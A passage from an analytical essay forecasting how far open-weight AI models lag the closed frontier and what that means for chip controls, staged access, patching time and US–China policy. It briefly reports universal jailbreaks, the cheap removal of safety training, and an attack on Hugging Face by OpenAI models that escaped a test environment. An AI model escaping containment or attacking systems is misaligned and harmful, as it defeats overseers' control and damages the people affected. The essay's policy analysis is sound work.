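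Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, doubted the headline and, in the same post, repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks. Their average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. That is 0.7 doublings longer than Raschka's 93 days, but almost exactly the five months used elsewhere in this section. Most of the apparent progress had come from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

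The date at which a straight line reaches zero also depends on where the line starts and ends. From the same index, yaroslavvb calculated a peak lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in late March 2027. If the line ends instead at DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, it reaches zero in September 2026, half a year earlier.

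Between DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5.2, the lag halved about every 12 months. A lag that keeps halving never reaches zero, but at that rate it would have fallen to 2.6 months by November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Raschka put the lag that day at 64 days, or 2.1 months. The trend forecast was therefore too high by 0.3 doublings, while a forecast that the lag would stay at 3.4 months would have been too high by 0.7. This result is mildly encouraging for trend forecasts, but it is a single test, and the trend starts at the highest point on the chart.

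The next such date is in 2027. Mozilla used data from METR, a group that measures AI models by how long a human would need for the tasks they can complete. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind, and that the closed leaders could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, then

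months until the lines cross = log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11

If the calculation starts from September 2026, open models would catch up with closed ones in August 2027. Like the forecast for December 2026, this one deserves little confidence, because a small error in either doubling time would move the date by months, and open models would never catch up if their doubling time were no shorter than that of closed models.

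### When open models reached the level of Mythos

Some forecasts estimated when other models would match a specific capability instead of extending an index. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, warned that Chinese models, possibly open-weight ones, could match it within nine months, according to Blockchain News' *Mythos Cyber Capabilities*. That would be by January 2027. A second account, from gentic.news, gives the range as six to nine months, but it wrongly describes Mythos as a group of security testers, so it is poor evidence of what Mollick wrote.

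Whether the forecast came true in August or November depends on what counts as Mythos-level capability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic define it as the ability to build a sophisticated, complete exploit without human help. They concluded in September that GLM-5.3 could do this. Z.ai had released the model in August, about four months after Mythos Preview.

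Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open releases are dangerous, but an independent test supports its conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The fixes point to the flaws, so this is easier than finding flaws from scratch.

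A broader definition, matching Mythos Preview across a range of hacking tests, gives a later date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The study came out in mid-October, so GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of mid-March to mid-April and was at best just reaching Mythos Preview's level. The clearest match came in November, seven months after Mythos Preview, with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found that model comparable to Mythos 5, which is slightly stronger than Mythos Preview.

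Judging by Moonshot's own figures, another open-weight model could have reached this level as early as Kimi did. Constantin reports that on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. A version trained without Moonshot's cuts to hacking data solved 90.5 percent, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent. The cuts therefore made Moonshot's model weaker but did little to delay public access to this capability, because DeepSeek's model scored higher than the one Moonshot released.

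Mollick's forecast was right on either definition. As a point forecast, nine months is off by 0.4 doublings if the gap was seven months and by 1.2 if it was four. But a forecast that something "could" happen "within nine months" is easy to satisfy, and "within two years" would also have been right. A forecast that named a benchmark and gave a probability for each month would have allowed a stricter test.

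In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert put the delay between a capability appearing inside a closed laboratory and someone reproducing it openly at 6 to 18 months. The observed gap of seven months is near the bottom of that range, although Anthropic must have had the model for some time before announcing it. Lambert also expected the best open models to fall further behind in overall ability. The evidence up to December 2026 doesn't clearly support that, since AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had stayed roughly the same.

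Forecasts of a widening gap have failed before. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* quotes a prediction that there would be "far more divergence" between closed and open models because leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. The essay argued that the gap was closing and cited an estimate of about a year, and later estimates were even shorter.

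Mythos also had a very short follower lag. Epoch AI notes the argument that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. By that account, a second closed developer needed weeks to catch up, while the public waited four to seven months. As in the space race, both competitors were already well advanced.

### Can the choice of cases produce any answer?

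Someone who knows the observed lag can always find a class that predicts it. In the three races that the Soviet Union won, the median American lag was 4 months, an error of only 0.3 doublings. A good argument for using this class is that the American projects were already under way, as those of open-weight developers usually are. But Soviet physicists were also already working on a fusion bomb when the United States tested one in 1952, so that case should be included for the same reason. Including it raises the median to 9.5 months and the error to 0.9 doublings.

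Averaging across classes does not avoid the choice among them. The mean of the five typical lags in the first table is about 90 months, an error of 4.2 doublings, because the hardware and satellite cases dominate it. The geometric mean is about 50 months, which is little better. Publishing the scores of every class at least lets readers see how much the choice matters, but only forecasts made before the outcome can show whether someone has chosen well.

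The cases are also less independent than they look. The same two governments competed in all six races, and versions of the same Soviet rocket served as the first intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite and the first astronaut. If each pair of n cases has a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Six cases with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. This makes the median for state followers very uncertain, but probably doesn't rescue it as a forecast. Leaving out any single race moves the median to either 15 or 36 months, and even 15 months is three times the observed lag. Dependence also affects the AI cases, because Moonshot builds each model on the last one, and this helps explain why no-change forecasts do well over a few months.

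A deeper objection is that building a bomb is a single threshold, while the AI frontier keeps moving. The Soviet Union permanently closed the gap with the first American bomb in 1949, but an open-weight model that matches an earlier leading model is still behind the current one. One reply is that each level of AI capability is also a single threshold, so the time open-weight models take to reach it can be compared with the historical lags.

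Some earlier technologies also had moving frontiers, but that alone does not make their lags good predictors. Soviet computers followed Western ones for decades with a median lag of about six years, which misses the observed AI gap by 3.8 doublings. Measuring the lag in product generations gives a better prediction. The first Soviet copy of IBM's System/360 came 7 years after the original, and IBM took 6 years to go from System/360 to System/370. That is a lag of 1.2 generations, which implies 10 months for AI.

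The objection still matters when people use a forecast, because a lag measured against a moving frontier can't show when open-weight models become good enough for a particular use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar. R1 and Kimi K3 had fairly similar lags at release (130 and 95 days by Raschka's measure), but Kimi K3 was more capable. A forecast of harm or benefit therefore also needs a fixed capability threshold.

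### A forecast for the end of 2027

To make the forecast checkable, we define the lag as the median of the latest figures that Epoch AI reports for general ability, CAISI for overall ability and AISI for hacking, for the best open-weight model at the end of 2027. In 2026 those figures were about four, six and five months, so the forecast starts from a lag of five months.

The growing American advantage in chips would add about a month and a half to the lag over a year if the simple compute model is right. But that advantage was already growing in 2026 without a clear increase in the lag, so adding one month seems more reasonable. The central forecast is therefore six months.

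The errors of the four no-change forecasts give a rough idea of the uncertainty. Their root mean square, a kind of average that gives more weight to large errors, is 0.85 doublings. If future errors follow a bell curve with that spread,

80 percent range = 6 × 2^(±1.28 × 0.85) ≈ 3 to 13 months

The observed range is similar to the 4 to 13 months from the normalised historical lags, although both calculations involve judgement. The observed range is based on only four overlapping comparisons, so the true range could easily be wider.

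The largest uncertainty is how much AI speeds up its developers' research. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead may be growing because American companies use AI to develop their next models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, a score that Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. This is consistent with faster progress, but one model is weak evidence of a lasting change, and the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

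The effect on the lag is smaller than one might expect. Let a be the leaders' pace in 2027 and b the followers' pace, where 1 is the pace of 2026. The followers begin five months behind, so after a year

lag = (5 + 12(a − b)) / a

The top of the fraction is the gap in capability, expressed in months of progress at the 2026 pace.

| Leaders' pace | Followers' pace | Capability gap, in months of 2026 progress | Lag |
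|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 months |
| 1.5 | 1 | 11 | 7.3 months |
| 2 | 1 | 17 | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 11 | 5.5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 3.3 months |

If leaders double their pace and followers gain half as much, the lag barely changes while the capability gap more than doubles. Anyone tracking only the lag would then miss a growing American lead. If everyone speeds up equally, the lag shrinks. Followers should get some of the speedup, because they can use published models and buy access to many closed ones. Leaders could keep their best research tools to themselves, which would make the rows with a large difference in pace more likely.

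The forecast would also change if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights after December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available, but it would be about 16 months behind by the end of 2027. American developers would probably have overtaken it by then, and if they stayed as close to the frontier as Amazon's Ergo was in December 2026, the lag would be about six months. An effective block on distillation or rented chips could add a few months, while the measured lag would shrink if leading companies waited longer to release their models.

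A lag of zero at the end of the year is unlikely but possible. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a 35 to 45 percent chance that an open-weight model will briefly take first place on a major index in 2027, and a 13 percent chance that one will hold it for at least a quarter of the year. It puts the median stay in first place at about seven weeks. If there is a 40 percent chance of one seven-week lead at a random time in the year, the chance that an open-weight model is in first place on any given day is about 5 percent (0.4 × 7/52). That is consistent with a forecast that gives a 10 percent chance of a lag below three months.

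Fable 5.2 offers an early test of the forecast. It had set its record on Epoch's index by 11 November 2026, so an open-weight model should match that score around May 2027 if the central forecast of six months is right. If none has matched it by mid-December 2027, the lag for that level will have passed 13 months, the top of the forecast range.

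## What a lag of months means for safety rules built on chokepoints

Many proposals for making AI safer depend on a chokepoint, such as the few companies that build the strongest models or make the chips for training them. If the open-weight lag is about six months, as forecast for the end of 2027, control over any particular capability lasts only about that long. The value of these proposals therefore depends on how much defenders can do in that time.

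### Where governments can apply control

Governments can act earliest on chips and data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs use so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can measure processing power, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in chip production. Governments could therefore require developers to report large training runs, keep an international register of chips or limit how many chips can work together. The paper presents these as options because its authors disagree about which are desirable.

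*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a firmer recommendation: "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and their recipient, inspectors would visit data centres, and chips could switch themselves off if someone moved them to the wrong country. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states. The paper also calls for companies to guard their weights and for governments to agree to prevent the spread of high-risk models.

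Governments can also test models before release. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours stronger powers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein quotes Amodei's view that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky.

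With staged access, a company gives defenders a new model before releasing it to the public. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give early access to security firms and researchers, who look for flaws in important open-source software.

Proposals for international agreements are less detailed. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan suggests that the United States and China adopt common safety guidelines, share information about people who misuse AI and set up an emergency hotline. Common guidelines would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals choose the least restricted model from either country.

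### The argument these policies share

The policies differ in detail but rely on the same four premises:

1. At first, only a few actors can build a dangerous capability.
2. Controls on those actors, or on their suppliers, keep it that way for a time T.
3. T is long enough to prepare defences or reach an agreement.
4. Nobody who can build the capability publishes it before T is over.

It is true that few companies can build a frontier model. But Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that terrorists and criminals don't need the frontier. They need a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching a fixed level keeps falling. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, then

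cost after t years = original cost / 3^t

A capability that cost $300 million to develop would cost $100 million after one year, $33 million after two and less than $4 million after four, even if chips became no cheaper. To keep restricting it, a government would have to monitor more buyers each year, including those buying ever smaller amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute from the start.

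Chip controls are therefore better at limiting who can reach the frontier than at keeping an old capability scarce. Toner similarly considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that even the newest capabilities escape control. Within weeks of Anthropic restricting Mythos Preview to Glasswing members, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running older open-weight models in parallel. This is good evidence that parts of a capability can spread early. But the firms were searching software in which Mythos Preview had already found flaws, which is easier than also having to decide where to look. Open-weight models took months to catch up in AISI's tests of complete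 attacks on simulated networks.

### A time budget for defenders

AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months (122 to 213 days). Open-weight models matched Mythos Preview within that range. Whether this lag is long enough depends on how quickly people can find flaws, fix them and install the fixes.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations then needed about 55 days to install half of the available patches for critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit. The table's figure of 14 days for finding flaws is an assumption.

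The wait for access depended on who the defender was. Glasswing members could start in April 2026. Other software makers waited about 60 days for Mythos 5 and then lost it for 18 days when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw it.

| Step | Software maker with early access | Software maker without early access |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for access | 0 days | 78 days |
| Finding flaws | 14 days | 14 days |
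| Writing and releasing patches | 52 days | 52 days |
| Customers installing half of the patches | 55 days | 55 days |
| Total | 121 days | 199 days |
| Time left if the lag is 4 months | 1 day | −77 days |
| Time left if the lag is 7 months | 92 days | 14 days |

Defenders with early access can just get half of the patches installed within a four-month lag, while those without it reach that point 11 weeks too late. A seven-month lag is long enough for both groups, but only barely for those without early access. Staged access therefore gains defenders almost as much time as lengthening the lag from four months to seven would.

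Patching half of these flaws is a low standard, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Verizon found that about 8 percent were still unpatched after a year, and a year is near the top of the forecast range for the open-weight lag. No plausible lag would give the slowest organisations enough time to patch at their current pace.

AI could speed up patching. If it halved the time needed to write and install patches, software makers with early access would finish in about 68 days, with nearly eight weeks to spare in the shorter case. But AI also finds more flaws to fix. Uren reports that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July 2026, probably because people had searched the code with AI.

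A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox from fixes that users had not yet received. Users are therefore at risk until they install a patch, even if the best open-weight model is far behind the frontier. But attackers need time to start using a newly published model, which gives defenders extra days that the table leaves out.

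A lag of months is much too short to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to enter into force after it opened for signature in July 1968. New START, signed in 2010 by only the United States and Russia, took ten months. Neither figure includes the time spent negotiating. Governments that start negotiating when a capability appears will probably be too late to contain it, though their treaty could cover later capabilities.

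### American policy on open weights in 2026

The premise that nobody publishes too early was false in 2026, because Chinese companies kept releasing strong models and American policy did little to stop them. The voluntary testing framework reportedly covers certain closed models but so far leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders could not check which models it covers. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order provides a structure for workable regulation but should have made it mandatory.

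The government acted more forcefully against a closed developer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Within days, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. The order cut off defenders who relied on Anthropic's models but did not delay open-weight models.

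Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July started a debate about banning Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered security warnings and limits on government purchases as alternatives to a ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which would restrict American dealings with them. Dozens of American technology companies replied with an open letter warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

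*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Amodei denied Anthropic had ever wanted a ban and called for mandatory safety testing of all models, open and closed. Anthropic and many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open ones.

In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Zhou (2026) confirms in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the government had not put any of the developers on the Entity List over distillation. In November, officials were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

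A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would probably do little for safety, because criminals could still download them and only law-abiding defenders would stop using them. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an attack on its systems. The company said this took hours instead of days.

A ban on publishing weights would face obstacles in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that nobody knows whether American law treats weights as speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a US government review in 2024 found too little evidence to justify restrictions. The review also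 recommended preparing to act if capabilities grew, and they have since grown a great deal.

Governments can test an open-weight model before its weights are public if the developer first offers it as a service. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The institutes could use the assessment to warn defenders, but they had no power to delay the release.

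### Weights that developers delayed or altered

Some Chinese developers have taken precautions of their own. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that these skills came from security material in the model's general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, though Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model. Removing both lowered the model's success rate on Moonshot's exploit test only from 90.5 to 81 percent.

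The difference matters little to an attacker who can choose among many flaws. If the model succeeds on a share p of them, the attacker has to try an average of 1/p before one works:

1 / 0.905 ≈ 1.1 flaws without the cuts, 1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.2 flaws with them

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. But the cuts didn't make the model safe. It refused none of the hacking tasks in AISI's tests, even though AISI ran it through Moonshot's own service. Refusals would have offered limited protection anyway. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model using less than $200 of compute.

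Closed models can also be misused. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on almost any topic, in models from xAI and Google. Those companies can still repair their safeguards, unlike developers who have published their models.

Moonshot also says that, as a principle, its open-weight releases should not advance the frontier in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. A general rule requiring that three-month gap would set a minimum lag of about 91 days, a month less than the 121 days that software makers with early access need in the time budget above. The rule would also rarely delay a release, because the lag in hacking is already longer than three months.

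Tse and colleagues propose a stricter system with two kinds of thresholds. Yellow lines are early warnings that call for more safety measures, and red lines are outcomes that developers must not allow. The placement of these lines depends partly on society's resilience, so a release that is too dangerous today could become acceptable once defences improve. Casper and colleagues caution, however, that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, because a careful developer bears the cost while the public receives most of the benefit.

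### Lengthening the delay or using it better

Governments could try to lengthen the lag, T, by tightening controls on chips. In the simple compute model, each doubling of the leaders' compute advantage adds 3.6 months to the lag, so leaders would have to roughly quadruple their advantage to extend a five-month lag to a year. That would be hard, but an extra month or two could still be valuable, because with a four-month lag, software makers with early access would have only one day to spare.

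In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying on one chokepoint, because a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat the policy. They say that to keep such a policy working, governments would then have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps the movement of researchers. They compare this to the 1990s, when the US government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back most of the restrictions on encryption, which made online banking and shopping possible.

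Toner proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Power companies could rework their security, software makers could build the best closed models into their defences, and governments could plan for recovery after a large attack. She suggests lengthening the buffer by modestly delaying open releases and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier:

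preparation time = warning before the closed release + open-weight lag

Defenders can do much of their work without the new model. A hospital can make backups and replace obsolete computers as soon as it has a credible warning, so two months of warning can help it as much as two more months of lag. Government testers could provide some of this warning by sharing the 30-day testing period with selected defenders, who would gain almost a month.

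Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued a year earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), that controlling AI's spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The main weakness of adaptation is that many organisations have to act at once. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at coordinating such work, which makes restrictions on a few companies look more attractive. Toner also warns that the buffer could be too short if several new dangers arrive together.

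The two sides disagree mainly about permanent restrictions. Toner supports delaying open releases for limited periods, and Kapoor and Narayanan think testing before release can give defenders useful time. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. The falling cost of reaching a given level of capability favours Toner's position, because it would make a permanent ban harder to enforce every year.

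The benefits of open weights are also a reason to prefer temporary limits to permanent ones. Mozilla gives the examples of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and of East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on phones without a signal. Neither group needs a model with the most advanced hacking skills. *Beyond the Binary* proposes matching the degree of openness to the results of a safety assessment, which would not restrict such projects. A six-month delay for the few models with dangerous skills would do their users some harm, but far less than a general ban on open weights.

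### An agreement with China on what to publish

China's cooperation would help more than an American ban, since most of the strongest publishers of open-weight models are Chinese. The Chinese government has its own reasons to be careful. Uren reports that in July it was considering export controls on open-weight models, and he doubts it will stay comfortable with the release of powerful hacking tools to everyone.

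An agreement would have to include American developers too, because their models would hold the lag to about six months even if Chinese companies stopped publishing. The two governments could agree on a minimum delay for models that pass a certain level in hacking or biology. A delay of seven months would have been enough for both kinds of software makers in the time budget. The rule would be unusually easy to monitor, because a company can't publish a model in secret and still attract users. Deciding which models are over the limit would be difficult, since results from different tests of the same model can differ by months. Developers might also leak weights anonymously or move to a country outside the agreement.

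In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian argues that cooperation is most feasible if it starts with specific dangers, proceeds in small steps and leaves room for economic development. A delay limited to a few capabilities meets those conditions better than a general treaty on AI. But China would give up a business advantage, and American companies that sell closed models would gain from it. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips, which could shorten the lag again.

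### Which harms a short delay reduces

A lag of a few months helps most when defenders can solve a problem once and distribute the solution quickly. Browser makers and cloud companies can find a flaw, fix it and update millions of machines within days. The lag helps much less for hospitals and power stations that run equipment no longer updated by its manufacturers. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

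Biological attacks are harder to prepare for. Suppliers of synthetic DNA could start screening orders for dangerous sequences within a few months, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Vaccines take longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval. Attackers also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can still try to stop them at those steps after the model is public. For some kinds of fraud, such as imitating a relative's voice, there is no software flaw to patch, and a delay mainly postpones the harm while people learn to be suspicious.

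A delay in publishing has no effect on dangers that arise inside the leading companies. Lawfare criticizes licensing systems that focus on public release for this reason. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the attackers were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment. Toner excludes the risk of losing control of AI from her argument, since people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. A delay also would not stop powerful states, which can train their own models or steal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that companies could protect their weights from a superpower.

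### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The International Atomic Energy Agency also schedules its nuclear inspections around how long a state would need to turn different materials into a weapon, which it estimates at anywhere from days to about a year. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. When these materials are ready to use, the agency aims to detect a theft or diversion within a month, which would give governments some chance to respond before the bomb was ready.

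Chips are similar enough to uranium that parts of this system would work for them too. Inspectors can count them, they can't be copied, and only a few factories make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivals can cooperate on such controls out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to have it.

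The main difference is that physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb also kept falling. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The spread of simple centrifuges weakened nuclear controls in a similar way, though much more slowly.

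The comparison with plutonium is least favorable for published weights, because nobody can recall them, whereas inspectors may be able to recover stolen plutonium. Detecting the release within a month, or even an hour, would therefore not help.

Nuclear policy also worked by deterring states from starting weapons programmes. The AI equivalent would be to persuade the few developers near the frontier to delay publishing their most dangerous models. Even if this succeeded, it would have to be repeated with each new capability, whereas a state that gave up the bomb usually had to be persuaded only once.
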